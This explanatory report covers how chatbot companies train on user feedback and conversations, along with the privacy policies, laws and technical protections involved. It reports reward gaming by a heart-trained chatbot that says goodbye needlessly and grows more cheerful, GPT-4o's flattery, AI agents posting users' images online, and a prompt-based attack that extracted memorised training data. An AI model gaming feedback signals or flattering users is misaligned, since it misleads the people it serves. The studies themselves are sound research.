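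Users of Meta's chatbot can hold a finger on a reply and add a heart. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict which replies would get a heart. Only about 0.1 percent of replies got one, and the researchers labelled the rest 0.

Replies without a heart all get the same label, whether or not users liked them. Suppose users like half of a million replies but add a heart to only one in 500 of those they like. Only 1,000 replies will get a heart, and the other 499,000 that users liked will be labeled the same as the 500,000 they didn't. The reward model could still learn which replies are better if every good reply were equally likely to get a heart. But people mostly added hearts in conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and often to say goodbye. A heart therefore depends both on how much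 someone likes a reply and on whether it is the kind of reply people react to, much as a click depends on both a page's appeal and its position.

The reward model predicted users' hearts well. Across ten versions of the chatbot, its average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in how often users added hearts. But it was poor at telling factual replies from false ones, and it sometimes marked down justified refusals.

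Meta then trained two new versions of the chatbot on a mix of rewards for helpfulness, safety and predicted hearts, and compared them with a version trained without the hearts reward.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts from users | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

In the training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart. With the highest weight, the chatbot sometimes said goodbye for no reason, even repeatedly in one conversation. Both new versions also sounded more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions.

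The 28 percent increase is also smaller than it sounds. It means about 1,280 hearts per million replies instead of 1,000.

Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week. A rise of 10 percentage points in the share of replies with hearts was correlated with 8 percent higher odds of returning, but this doesn't show that a chatbot trained to collect hearts will keep more users. Returning also doesn't show that someone benefited, since a person may come back to an assistant because it solves their problems or because it flatters them. OpenAI's ratings didn't distinguish between these reasons before the GPT-4o update.

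### Simulated users

Researchers often test these methods on simulated users, like those in the study by Williams and colleagues, because real people are slow to respond. Kleine Buening and colleagues used simulated users to test whether a model could adapt to one person's taste. After 50 exchanges with a simulated user who liked short, casual answers, the trained model's replies beat the original model's more than 85 percent of the time. *UPSHIFT* (Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues, 2026) adapted a model to 40 simulated users without retraining it, by recording how the model's internal activity changed after each user's feedback and adding the average change when the model answered new questions. Both results are promising, but a simulated user may state preferences more consistently than a real one.

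Language models prompted to act as users tend to be unrealistic. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues at Google Research and Georgia Tech, 2026) describes simulators trained on WildChat conversations instead. An AI model had labelled 14 percent of the real users' reactions as criticism, 1 percent as praise and the rest as neutral. Because people often don't say what they think of a reply, the simulators learned to produce private thoughts and a rating out of 5 before each message. The largest simulator's ratings had a correlation of 0.45 with the reference ratings, which is useful but far from exact. The reference ratings also came from an AI model, so this test doesn't show how well the simulator would match people's own opinions.

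Kongsilp used simulated users to study what happens when a model learns from reactions every day. A small language model with 0.6 billion parameters shopped in a simulated online store and trained each night on the attempts that had apparently gone well. When Kongsilp used the true outcomes to select those attempts, the model's score on test purchases rose from 13 to about 62 out of 100 within a week and stayed there. When the model judged its own attempts, its score rose and then fell.

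A separate model then judged the attempts by reading the users' reactions. Some simulated users were polite about failures ("thank you so much for trying!"), and the judge counted these reactions as successes. Three of five runs collapsed after the first night, and the model mostly stopped buying anything. Kongsilp then had the judge ignore any reaction that wasn't a clear verdict on the result. With this change, four of five runs scored between 53 and 60 after two weeks. But clear verdicts were rare, leaving only about two lessons a day. By day 60 those four runs had fallen to between 9 and 22, for unknown reasons.

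Interpreting users' reactions more accurately doesn't help if users can't tell whether they got what they wanted. In a customer-service test, the simulated customers couldn't see the database the agent was supposed to change, so they often sincerely thanked it for work it hadn't done. The judge interpreted the thanks correctly, but 80 percent of the conversations it chose for training were failures. Training on the chosen conversations lowered the share of test tasks that a 1.7-billion-parameter model completed from 23 percent to 4 percent in a month. Training on the true outcomes also lowered its score, to 13 percent, so misleading thanks may explain only part of the drop.

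The models were very small, and in the shop they mostly learned to complete a purchase, so the speed of the collapse may not apply to commercial assistants. The problem that users can't see every effect of an answer is more general. Someone who asks about ibuprofen can tell whether the answer was clear and friendly, but may not notice a rise in their blood pressure.

### Are users a cheaper source than paid labellers?

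A company pays nothing extra for a click or a heart, but it needs a great many users to collect enough of them. Meta's reward model learned from 100,000 replies with hearts, and at a rate of 0.1 percent it takes about 100 million replies to collect that many. If paid labellers took two minutes per judgement and earned $31 an hour, the average pay for AI trainers mentioned earlier, 100,000 judgements would cost about $103,000. A company that uses 256 of Nvidia's H100 chips for a day or two in each round of training, as Meta did, could probably afford that, so saving money may not be the main reason to use clicks and hearts for simple ratings. Judgements by doctors and lawyers cost several times more, but ordinary users can't replace these experts.

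The better argument for learning from users is that they bring their own questions and know things that labellers don't, such as which code they kept or whether an explanation suited them. Jin and colleagues found that the requests in their WildChat data were more varied than those in two datasets from paid labellers, though the difference from one of these, HelpSteer2, was slight. Variety among users also helped, with conversations from 1,268 people working better as training data than the same amount from ten.

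None of these studies compares equal numbers of user reactions and paid judgements on the same replies, so it isn't clear which gives better training per judgement. Paid judgements are still needed to check what users can't. In Meta's experiment, helpfulness scores from a separate reward model trained on annotators' comparisons fell while the number of hearts rose.

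## How did companies come to train on their users' conversations?

Companies learn from their users by training on interaction data, the record of what people type, receive and do in a product. Some companies ask permission first, while others train on the data unless the user objects, which is called default-on training. By late 2026 default-on training was usual for consumer chatbots, although several of the largest technology companies had moved toward asking first in 2019, after the public learned that people were listening to voice assistant recordings.

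### From voice recordings to a free preview

Amazon, Google and Apple had people listen to a sample of what customers said to their voice assistants, to check whether the software had interpreted it correctly. Few customers knew this until 2019. That year, Bloomberg described the workers who transcribed recordings from Amazon's Alexa, the Belgian broadcaster VRT obtained recordings from Google Assistant, and a contractor told The Guardian about hearing medical details and other private information in recordings from Apple's Siri. Some recordings had started by accident, when the software misidentified another sound as the assistant's name.

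Apple suspended the reviews, apologised, and said it would resume only with recordings from people who opted in. Google paused its reviews and said it would ask users to confirm their choice before it restarted. Amazon continued its reviews but let customers opt out. The difference matters most for people who never open the settings, because Amazon could still use their recordings and Apple would not. Most chatbot companies later chose an approach closer to Amazon's.

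OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 as a free "research preview". It said in its announcement that it wanted users' feedback to learn about the system's strengths and weaknesses, and it encouraged them to report bad answers through the interface.

In 2023 OpenAI began to treat businesses and consumers differently. In March, it stopped training on data that customers sent through its API, which lets other companies' software use its models, unless they opted in. In April, it let ChatGPT users opt out of training, but those who did had to give up their saved chat history. Users can now opt out and keep their history, according to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, but training is still off by default for businesses and on by default for consumers.

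Other companies turned on training by default with less notice. In July 2024, users of the social network X discovered a setting, already on, that allowed the chatbot Grok to be trained on their posts and their conversations with it.

### Anthropic's change of August 2025

Anthropic changed its policy later. Until September 2025, its policy was to train on people's conversations with Claude only if they had explicitly opted in, apart from exceptions such as feedback they submitted. *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) announced the end of that policy. The new terms covered the Free, Pro and Max plans, including programming sessions in Claude Code from those accounts. Existing users saw a pop-up window with the training setting and had until 8 October to decide. After that date, they had to make a selection to keep using Claude.

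The choice also determines how long Anthropic keeps the data. For users who refuse training, the company kept its existing 30-day period, which, according to its current help pages, is how long it takes to remove a conversation from its systems after the user deletes it. For users who allow training, it may keep data for up to five years. Anthropic says it stores the data in its training systems in de-identified form. If a user deletes a conversation, the company won't use it in future training, but it can't easily remove what a model has already learned from it.

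The training permission and the longer period apply only to new or resumed chats. If someone asked about ibuprofen in 2024 and adds a question to the same chat in 2026, Anthropic's training data can include the entire conversation.

People describe this policy in contradictory ways. Anthropic calls it a choice, some press reports call it opt-in, and researchers at Stanford University call it opt-out. The confusion is partly because users have to pass a screen that shows the setting, which is more than many companies offer. But Anthropic's earlier policy left the setting off until users turned it on, which is different from just showing it to them.

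### What six companies' policies allowed

*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), by King, Klyman and colleagues at Stanford, compares the privacy policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The researchers started from each company's main privacy policy, followed its links, and opened an account with each chatbot to find policies that appeared only there. They collected 28 documents, mostly as they stood in May 2025. Anthropic changed its privacy policy while they were making the comparison.

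The researchers sorted the contents by hand, using categories based mainly on California's consumer privacy law, which all six companies must follow. A second researcher checked each person's work. They chose not to use language models for this because of the risk of errors.

The researchers concluded that, once Anthropic had switched, all six companies appeared to train on users' chats by default. The evidence is weakest for Amazon, whose written policies didn't mention the subject. For Amazon, they relied on a notice in its Nova chatbot that the company might review and keep users' interactions to improve its services, "including AI models". Their results table lists Amazon as "not specified".

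Some policies also allowed training on data other than chats. Microsoft's covered data from its search engine Bing and people's interactions with advertisements, and Meta's covered posts, photos and captions, but not private messages. Microsoft was the only company whose policies described removing details such as names, phone numbers and addresses from chats before training. Others may have done so without mentioning it. Anthropic's August 2025 announcement, however, mentioned filtering or obscuring sensitive data, and OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* now describes steps to reduce personal information in training datasets.

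The companies also had different rules for teenagers. Anthropic didn't accept users under 18, and Microsoft accepted them but didn't train on the chats of those who were signed in. Google trained on teenagers' chats only if they opted in. For Amazon, Meta and OpenAI, King and colleagues found no separate rule and inferred that the companies probably treated teenagers like adults. This inference is reasonable for Meta and OpenAI but less so for Amazon, because the paper's text and table contradict each other on whether Amazon let teenagers have accounts.

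A privacy policy shows what a company reserves the right to do. Most of these policies said the company "may" train on users' conversations, and King and colleagues assumed that a company did so unless it had ruled this out. That assumption is sensible for a cautious user, but it doesn't establish how many conversations a company trained on or which ones it discarded.

The researchers' complaint about clarity is easier to verify. They had to read six OpenAI documents to work out that company's practices, which few users would do. In nearly every case, they found that secondary pages described practices that the main policy left out.

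### GitHub's turn

GitHub, which Microsoft owns, stores code for millions of programmers and sells an assistant called Copilot. In March 2026 it announced that from 24 April it would train on interaction data from Copilot Free, Pro and Pro+ users unless they opted out. Those who had already opted out of letting GitHub use this data for product improvements didn't have to do so again. Students and teachers with free Pro accounts were exempt, according to heise online's *Only with opt-out* (2026).

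The data GitHub lists goes well beyond chats. It includes the suggestions a programmer accepts or modifies, the code around the cursor, comments, file names, the structure of the project, how the programmer moves through it, and thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Accepted and modified suggestions are the kind of implicit feedback Cursor and Tencent had already used to train their own coding models.

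In *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026), GitHub said that it would not train on the contents of private repositories "at rest", meaning code in storage that only the owner and people they invite can open. But Copilot has to read some of that code to help with it, and whatever it reads becomes interaction data, which GitHub may train on. If a programmer asks Copilot for help with 30 of the 200 files in a private project, GitHub may train on the parts of those 30 that Copilot used, but not on the other 170. A programmer who reads only that GitHub doesn't train on stored private code could easily conclude that it doesn't train on any private code.

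GitHub may also share the data with its affiliates, including Microsoft, but a user's opt-out applies to them too. GitHub promised not to give the data to outside AI companies for their own training.

### The settings in late 2026

The entries below for ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and GitHub Copilot describe the companies' terms in 2026, except for a few details about Claude that date from 2025. The entries for Meta AI and Microsoft Copilot, a general chatbot separate from GitHub Copilot, come from King and colleagues and describe the terms in May 2025.

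| Assistant | Training by default | How to refuse | How long the company keeps chats | Human review to improve the product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes, on Free, Plus and Pro | Turn off "Improve the model for everyone" | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days, with exceptions | Yes, unless the user has opted out |
| Claude | Yes, though users see the setting when they sign up | Change the training setting under Privacy | Up to 30 days after deletion, or up to five years if the user allows training | Yes, if the user allows training |
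| Gemini | Yes | Turn off "Keep Activity" | 18 months unless the user changes it; up to three years for reviewed chats | Yes, for some saved chats |
| GitHub Copilot | Yes, on Free, Pro and Pro+ | Opt out under Privacy | No period in the announcement | Not covered in the announcement |
| Microsoft Copilot (2025) | Yes | Opt out in settings | For a limited time | Not specified |
| Meta AI (2025) | Yes | No clear route | As long as Meta needs them | Not specified, but contractors have described it |

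Businesses get different terms. OpenAI doesn't train by default on data from ChatGPT Business, Enterprise, Edu or Healthcare, or from its API. Anthropic's new terms didn't cover Claude for Work, its government and education products, or its API, and GitHub exempted Copilot Business and Enterprise. King and colleagues found that companies typically exclude enterprise data, and described a two-tiered system in which paying customers have privacy by default. But customers need a business account to get that default, since people who pay for ChatGPT Pro, Claude Max or Copilot Pro+ are treated the same by default as people who pay nothing.

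Published accounts give different retention periods for Gemini chats because Google has several. Google normally deletes chats after 18 months, but users can change this to 3 or 36 months or turn off automatic deletion. If a user turns off Keep Activity, Google still holds new chats for 72 hours, according to Notebookcheck. If human reviewers have read a chat, Google keeps a copy, disconnected from the user's account, for up to three years, even if the user deletes the original.

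### What an opt-out leaves open

Opting out of training usually covers only data created afterward. OpenAI promises not to train on new conversations after a user opts out, and GitHub stops collecting data at that point. Someone who finds the setting after using ChatGPT for two years can therefore exclude only their new conversations.

Rating an answer in ChatGPT lets OpenAI use the whole conversation for training, even if the user has opted out. Two of OpenAI's help pages say that after a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, the company may train on "the entire conversation associated with that feedback". If a user describes their medical history, asks twenty questions, and then presses thumbs-down because the last answer was too long, OpenAI may train on the medical history too.

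This rule has a practical reason, because developers learn little from a rating if they can't see what the user asked. But they would often need only the last few messages, and a person who has refused training would probably not expect one click to override that choice for everything they had written.

When a user clicks thumbs up or thumbs down, Anthropic stores the entire related conversation for up to five years and may train on it after removing the link to the user's identity. An earlier version of its policy, in *How long do you store personal data*, set this period at ten years.

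Safety is another common exception. Anthropic may train the models that enforce its rules on conversations that its systems flag, whatever the user has chosen. OpenAI may train on sessions in Daybreak, a programme that gives approved users access to more sensitive cybersecurity work, even when they have opted out of training elsewhere. Even when Keep Activity is off, Google uses chats to protect its users and the public, with help from human reviewers.

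Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, has a separate setting for training on the wider environment it works in, and changing the ChatGPT setting doesn't affect it. Users can keep a single conversation out of training by using a temporary chat in ChatGPT or an incognito chat in Anthropic's Claude.

### Project Lily

Cox (2026) used leaked documents and real prompts to describe how OpenAI pays hundreds of contractors to read ChatGPT conversations. The news site 404 Media published his report, *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, on 14 September 2026.

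A reviewer receives a conversation without the username. A summary above the conversation shows what ChatGPT remembers about the user, which can include their interests, what they have used the chatbot for, and roughly where they live. The reviewer writes a short account of what the user was trying to do, then criticises several possible replies and rates each from one to seven, according to International Business Times Australia's *Inside Project Lily*.

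The ratings mostly concern tone and usefulness. Reviewers check whether a reply answers the question and mark it down for flattery, too many emojis, a patronising manner or stock AI phrases. They also watch for ChatGPT pretending to be a person. According to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*, ChatGPT is allowed to write that it found information, but not that it knows what an experience is like.

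Reviewers don't grade factual accuracy, except to flag obvious mistakes. For the ibuprofen question, they could mark down a reply that praised the user for asking, but they might not notice an error about the user's tablets. Tom's Hardware suggests that OpenAI probably has other teams to check facts, and reports that safety reviews are separate.

The project pairs users' real questions with judgements that don't depend on whether the user enjoyed the answer. This makes it a sensible response to the flattery OpenAI failed to catch in GPT-4o, although the leaked documents don't name the model OpenAI is training. How well it works depends on the instructions. One reviewer said they changed often and sometimes contradicted each other, which would make ratings from different weeks hard to compare.

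The reviewer also said the work paid more than $50 an hour. Crossing Hurdles, a recruitment firm, finds some of the workers, and Mercor, which also supplies doctors and lawyers for AI training, handles the payments.

OpenAI told 404 Media that a model called Privacy Filter removes names, addresses, emails and phone numbers before anyone reads a conversation. The company acknowledged that the filter can miss unusual identifying details, especially in short conversations. A message such as "I'm the only vet in my village and my husband doesn't know I'm ill" is also harder to filter because it contains no names or numbers. The memory summary adds to the risk because it can combine details from separate chats. 404 Media saw several conversations in which users had asked ChatGPT to keep what they wrote secret.

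404 Media asked OpenAI where it told users that people might read their chats. The company replied only after the article was published, pointing to a help page. Tom's Hardware found that the notice there was at least two years old. King and colleagues had also found references to human review for model training in OpenAI's documents in 2025. So OpenAI had disclosed the practice, but where most users were unlikely to see it. Google is more direct. TechRadar's *Gemini warned me humans might review my chats* reproduces a warning that appeared in the chatbot itself.

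Cox thought that most of ChatGPT's 900 million users probably didn't know about the reviewers, and a person who works with the prompts agreed, but neither had surveyed users.

OpenAI now says its staff or contractors may look at a conversation to investigate abuse or security incidents, provide support, deal with legal matters, or improve its models. Opting out of training rules out only the last of these.

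Anthropic confirmed that it, too, uses human review to improve Claude. According to The Insider's *OpenAI платит людям-подрядчикам за чтение личных переписок пользователей с ChatGPT*, a Russian report on the investigation, Anthropic said that it reviews only conversations from users who have the setting "Help improve our AI models" turned on, and that it first removes account identifiers such as email addresses. International Business Times Australia contrasted this opt-in with OpenAI's default, but the contrast is weaker if King and colleagues are right that Anthropic's setting is also on unless the user turns it off.

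### Why companies want the data

In public, the companies mostly say that they train on conversations to improve their products. OpenAI says that training on users' content makes its models more accurate and better at solving people's particular problems. Microsoft has argued that a greater variety of conversations helps Copilot with regional languages and cultural references. Anthropic said its policy change would improve its models' coding, analysis and reasoning, and help its safety systems catch more harmful conversations while flagging fewer harmless ones.

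These claims are plausible, but the announcements contain little evidence for them. GitHub offered the most evidence. It had trained models on interaction data from Microsoft's employees over the previous year, and it reported "increased acceptance rates in multiple languages". It didn't publish the size of the increase, the number of people involved or the comparison it had made.

Even a large increase would support only part of GitHub's case. The company also told users that their data would help Copilot suggest more secure code and catch bugs before release, but a programmer can accept an insecure suggestion without noticing. Microsoft's engineers may also work differently from students or hobbyists. GitHub reasonably cited this as a reason to collect more varied data, but it also means that the experiment with employees can't show how much consumers' data will add.

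The commercial reasons have to be partly inferred, because companies rarely discuss them. King and colleagues point to a shortage of new training text. Developers have already collected much of what is on the public web, more sites now block their crawlers, and some publishers charge for access. A company with millions of users has a supply of new text that its competitors can't collect. This gives companies a motive to train on conversations, but doesn't establish that it was the reason for any particular policy change.

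Competition is another likely reason. GitHub described its new policy as in line with "established industry practices", and Cursor, a rival, was already releasing models trained on its users' reactions. GitHub probably took this into account, though its announcement doesn't mention Cursor.

The default setting strongly affects how much data a company gets, because most people never change their settings. Suppose a chatbot has a million users and only 5 percent ever change the training setting. If training is off by default, the company gets data from at most 50,000 people. If training is on by default, it gets data from at least 950,000, or 19 times as many. Users' opinions about training could be the same in both cases. OpenAI's name for its training setting, "Improve the model for everyone", may also discourage people from turning it off. King and colleagues argue that the wording is designed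 to make users feel guilty.

The exemption for businesses probably exists because they have more bargaining power than individual consumers. A business may refuse to buy a product that could expose its secrets, and its lawyers can ask for a contract that forbids training, while a single consumer who objects can only change a setting or leave. The aim of building a better model would not easily explain the exemption on its own, because an engineer's work at a large company would probably be at least as useful for training a coding assistant as a beginner's weekend project.

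Companies may still pay people to judge the conversations they collect. If a Project Lily reviewer earns $50 an hour and spends ten minutes on a conversation, OpenAI pays about $8 for the judgement and nothing to the user who provided the conversation, who may even be paying for a subscription.

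## What have users agreed to, and what protects them?

On 25 September 2026, OpenAI disclosed 53 cases in which its AI agents had posted ChatGPT users' images on image-hosting websites. The agents had access to the images because OpenAI kept them as training data. *OpenAI admits to posting ChatGPT users' photos online* (The Brussels Times, 2026) describes the affected users as having agreed to training, while *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents* (Mills, 2026) describes them as not having opted out. When a setting is on by default, both descriptions can fit a user who has never seen it.

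The links to the images weren't publicly listed, and the hosting companies have removed most of the images. OpenAI wouldn't tell Reuters when the agents had posted the images or whether the images showed real people, according to The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI investigates rogue AI agents after ChatGPT user images leaked*. It is also unclear whether "53 cases" means 53 images or 53 users.

### Does leaving a setting on count as agreeing?

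The case for training on users' chats by default is that a better and safer model benefits everyone, that the chats cover a wider range than paid labellers' work, and that anyone who objects can opt out.

The companies have published little evidence for the claim about better products. The claim about variety has more support, since Jin and colleagues found that real users' requests were more varied than those in two labelled datasets. But a company could get varied data by asking permission. If 1 percent of ChatGPT's 900 million users agreed, OpenAI would have nine million volunteers. That would be enough even for collecting hearts, which Meta's users gave to only one reply in a thousand, because nine million people would receive the 100 million replies that Meta needed after about 11 replies each. Volunteers might differ from other users, for example by being more interested in technology,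 so a company that asked would lose some variety, but it would still have enough data.

The opt-out argument depends on people using the opt-out. King and colleagues argue that defaults are "sticky", especially when the effect of a setting is invisible, but they give no opt-out rate for any chatbot. Some of the best measurements come from pensions. In 2001 Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea studied an American company that had started enrolling new employees in its pension plan automatically. About 86 percent took part, compared with 49 percent of similar employees who had to sign up themselves. The default seems to have made the difference for roughly 37 employees in every 100, and neither percentage shows how many people wanted a pension. Chatbot users have even less reason to notice a default, because a pension contribution appears on every payslip and training on chats has no visible effect.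 A low opt-out rate would therefore be poor evidence that users approve.

Users could in theory learn about training from the terms, but King and colleagues cite an estimate that reading the privacy policies people encounter would take hundreds of hours. People also reveal more in a conversation than on a form. Someone who asks a chatbot about HIV treatment may also explain how they caught the virus.

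Chats contain information about other people too. A woman who asks whether her father can take ibuprofen with his heart tablets has disclosed his heart condition. She can turn training off, but he has no setting to change and probably doesn't know about the conversation. Asking her permission would not solve this, since she can't consent for him.

King and colleagues recommend that the law require companies to ask users' permission before training on their chats, and that companies never enrol children by default. The evidence on defaults supports the first recommendation. Companies already ask business customers first, so they can evidently build good products without enrolling everyone by default.

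### Europe lets companies train without consent, on conditions

Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company needs a legal basis to process personal data. One basis is consent, which must be a clear choice. The regulation's opening text rules out silence, inactivity and pre-ticked boxes as consent, so a company can't treat users as having consented just because they left a setting on.

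Companies can instead rely on legitimate interest. They must have a lawful purpose and need the data to achieve it, and the rights of the people concerned must not outweigh the companies' interest. Companies must also tell those people that they can object. King and colleagues found that every company in their comparison whose policies mentioned the GDPR relied on legitimate interest.

A German consumer organisation, Verbraucherzentrale NRW, challenged Meta's use of this approach in court. Meta planned to train on public posts from Facebook and Instagram, and began about a year late after regulators raised concerns. On 23 May 2025, the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused to stop the training. Meta claimed an economic interest in developing and selling a new AI product, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). The Decoder reports that the court still treated the posts as personal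 data after Meta had removed names and other identifiers, but found that Meta's interest outweighed users' privacy concerns. Users had until 26 May, three days after the decision, to object or make their profiles private before training began.

Freshfields (2025), another law firm, considers the decision convincing and notes that it is consistent with the assessments of European regulators. But the decision has limited value as a precedent for chatbots. The court was ruling on an urgent request, which it examines less fully than an ordinary case, and the dispute was about public posts. Someone who tells a chatbot about an illness reasonably expects more privacy than someone who posts a holiday photo publicly, so a court could weigh the interests differently.

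Other authorities were less sure. Ireland's data protection regulator, which supervises Meta for the whole EU, let the training go ahead on condition that Meta took strict measures. Thomas Fuchs, the data protection commissioner for Hamburg, dropped his emergency proceedings after the Cologne ruling. He told Computer Weekly that he still thought the training should stop and that he expected the European Court of Justice to decide the matter eventually. In August 2025 a Dutch organisation, SOMI, lost a similar case in Germany because it had applied too late. *Meta sees German injunction bid over AI training rejected in privacy case* (Tar, 2025) reports that the court documents nevertheless described Meta's training as a likely breach of EU privacy law. Meta denies breaking the law.

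The Cologne decision still encouraged companies to train on Europeans' data, a practice regulators had halted the year before. Meta began within days, and LinkedIn announced in September 2025 that it would start in November. Both companies rely on legitimate interest and offer an opt-out, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta, LinkedIn Capitalize on Legal Window to Mine EU User Data* (2025).

Italy has been stricter about what companies tell their users. In March 2023 its regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and ChatGPT went offline there for about a month. OpenAI restored the service after adding, among other things, a way to object to training. In December 2024 the regulator fined OpenAI €15 million, partly for training ChatGPT on personal data without first identifying an adequate legal basis. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and said it would appeal, so the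 fine alone doesn't settle whether the training was lawful.

On 3 July 2026 the same regulator decided a case against Character.AI, a service for chatting with fictional characters. Mondaq's *When AI Meets Children* explains that the company's privacy policy told users their data "may be used to train and improve" its models. The company hadn't yet begun to refine its models on chats from Europe, but the regulator still found a violation because an ordinary reader could have concluded that the company was already doing so. The regulator also found that the company hadn't properly told users about their right to object. The decision could affect many other companies, because most of the policies that King and colleagues read also used the word "may".

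Regulators can order a company to change a default as well as its wording. Italy fined Meta €805 million over the Facebook app's access to photos on people's phones and gave it 60 days to turn the feature off by default and ask for separate consent, according to news.at's *Meta muss in Italien 805 Millionen Euro Strafe zahlen*. The investigation did not cover AI training, and Meta had denied training on those photos.

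### The United States relies on state laws and broken promises

No U.S. federal law gives people a full right to opt out of AI training, as Scripps News points out. Privacy law is mostly left to the states. California's Consumer Privacy Act is the broadest, and King and colleagues counted 19 other states with consumer privacy laws by 2025.

Californians can find out what a company holds about them, correct it, have it deleted, limit the use of sensitive details, and stop the company from selling or sharing their data. These rights don't include a general right to refuse to have their data used for training. A company that trains its own model on a customer's chats hasn't obviously sold them to anyone. The right to limit the use of sensitive details comes closest, but users must know about it and invoke it. California's law also excludes most publicly available information, which the GDPR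 covers.

At the federal level, the main check is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. In February 2024, its staff warned that a company might break the law if it began to train AI on customers' data and disclosed this only through a quiet change to its terms that applied to data it already held. The warning did not create a new rule, and it leaves room for changes that a company announces openly and applies only to new data. GitHub's April 2026 change largely fits that description. Anthropic also gave notice, but its new terms cover older messages if the user resumes the chat, which is closer to what the FTC's staff warned about.

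The FTC has made three companies delete algorithms as well as the personal data used to build them. One was the company formerly called Weight Watchers, which had illegally collected children's health data. The remedy is severe, but it makes sense because deleting only the data would let a company keep what it had gained from that data. However, King and colleagues found that by 2025 the FTC had taken no such action over privacy against a large developer of language models.

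The same company can therefore treat people differently depending on where they live. In December 2025, Meta began using people's conversations with its AI tools to personalise advertising, except in the EU, the United Kingdom and South Korea (Naidu, 2026, *Trends in AI data collection by Big Tech and regulatory responses*). Americans could not opt out. US state protections may also weaken. The same month, President Trump signed an order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, though it isn't clear whether the order will affect general privacy laws, which mostly don't mention AI.

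### Why a model can keep what a user deletes

Training a language model means raising the probability it gives to the text in its training data. Most sentences share patterns with millions of others, so the model can predict them without storing any one of them. A phone number has no such pattern, so the model has to store it to predict it reliably. Someone guessing ten random digits has a 1 in 10 billion chance of getting them all right, but a model that has learned to give each correct digit a probability of 0.9 will produce the whole number 35 percent of the time. Storing training text in this way is called memorisation, and it is more likely when the same text appears many times in the data.

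In 2023 Milad Nasr and colleagues showed that outsiders could extract memorised text from ChatGPT. In one attack, they told it to repeat a single word forever. It eventually stopped and sometimes output passages from its training data, including people's contact details. With about $200 of queries, the researchers recovered more than 10,000 passages. OpenAI later blocked that request, but this didn't remove the passages from the model. Similarly, Anthropic trains its models not to repeat personal data, but the models may still contain it.

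The recovered passages matched text on the web, so the experiment doesn't show how often models reproduce users' private chats. A chat that appears once in an enormous dataset is probably hard to extract. The risk is greater for details that a person repeats in many chats, such as an address they paste into every letter.

Deleting a chat removes the company's record of it but doesn't change a model already trained on it. Training adjusts the model in many small steps, each building on the last. A developer can't just subtract one chat's contribution, because every later step would have been slightly different without it. Christine Steffen of Verbraucherzentrale NRW gave this as a reason for Meta's users to object before training began. Meta now also applies its chatbot's opt-out to earlier conversations, according to Scripps News. This can keep those conversations out of future training but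 can't remove them from a finished model.

### Removing names is cheap and incomplete

De-identification means removing the details that link data to a person. It is inexpensive, and a developer can still read and learn from the result. OpenAI has published a version of its Privacy Filter, which searches text for eight kinds of detail, including names, addresses and account numbers. On a standard test, it found 98 percent of the identifying text.

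OpenAI (2026) also tested the filter on about 1,200 short English examples that contained no hint of what the detail was, and compared the results with those for examples in which a clue came first, such as "This is my home landline number".

| Detail | Found with a clue before it | Found without a clue |
|---|---|---|
| Email address | 100% | 96% |
| Name | 99% | 89% |
| Phone number | 92% | 32% |
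| Private date, such as a date of birth | 89% | 22% |
| Address | 41% | 21% |
| All eight kinds | 86% | 58% |

If a chat contains three details and the filter has a 98 percent chance of catching each, at least one will get through about 6 percent of the time. If the chance is 58 percent, at least one will get through about 80 percent of the time. The true rate for ChatGPT is unknown. People usually give some context, which helps the filter, and OpenAI uses a version tuned for its own purposes. On one set of medical and legal questions, tuning raised the share of identifying text that the filter caught from 80 to 96 percent.

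Even a perfect version of the filter would miss a lot of personal information, because illness, occupation and family relationships aren't among its eight categories. A stricter filter could remove these details, but it would also remove much of what makes the chat useful. For example, a question about ibuprofen and blood pressure tablets is worthless for training if the filter removes the mention of the tablets. OpenAI warns that its filter does not guarantee anonymisation.

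Images need different methods, and Microsoft says it removes metadata and blurs faces before training. OpenAI told Reuters it strips metadata, names and contact information, but three people familiar with its practices said identifying details might remain.

De-identification had another drawback for the users whose images OpenAI's agents posted. According to PetaPixel's *OpenAI Says Agents Leaked 53 Private Images From ChatGPT Users* (2026), the company said it couldn't notify them because its methods and privacy policy prevented it from linking the images back to the people who had provided them. The lack of a link protects a user from a stranger who finds the image, but a friend can still recognise someone whose face is in it, and that person will not hear about the leak from OpenAI. Without the link, it would presumably also be hard for OpenAI to find and delete a particular user's images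 on request.

### Adding noise during training

Differential privacy limits how much any one person's data can affect the trained model. Suppose two datasets are identical except that one includes a certain person's data. Training is differentially private if, for any set of possible results,

P(result with the person's data) ≤ exp(ε) × P(result without it)

and the same holds with the two datasets swapped. A smaller ε gives more protection. (Practical versions add a tiny allowance to the right-hand side.)

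Suppose somebody thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a woman's chats were in the training data, and then studies the model. With ε at 1, their findings can't justify an estimate above exp(1) ÷ (1 + exp(1)), or 73 percent. With ε at 0.1, the limit is 52 percent. With ε at 8, it is 99.97 percent, so the guarantee provides very little protection, although real attacks usually fall well short of the limit.

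To get this guarantee, the training program caps how far each person's data can push the model in one step, then adds random noise to the total. Suppose the cap is 1 and the noise is typically about 10. If 1,000 people's chats push the model the same way, their combined push of 1,000 is far larger than the noise, but a push of 5 from five people asking about a rare drug is too small to distinguish from it. So the noise that hides an individual also hides what the model could have learned from small groups, who may need better answers most. Developers can reduce the problem by using more people's data in each step, which takes more computing power.

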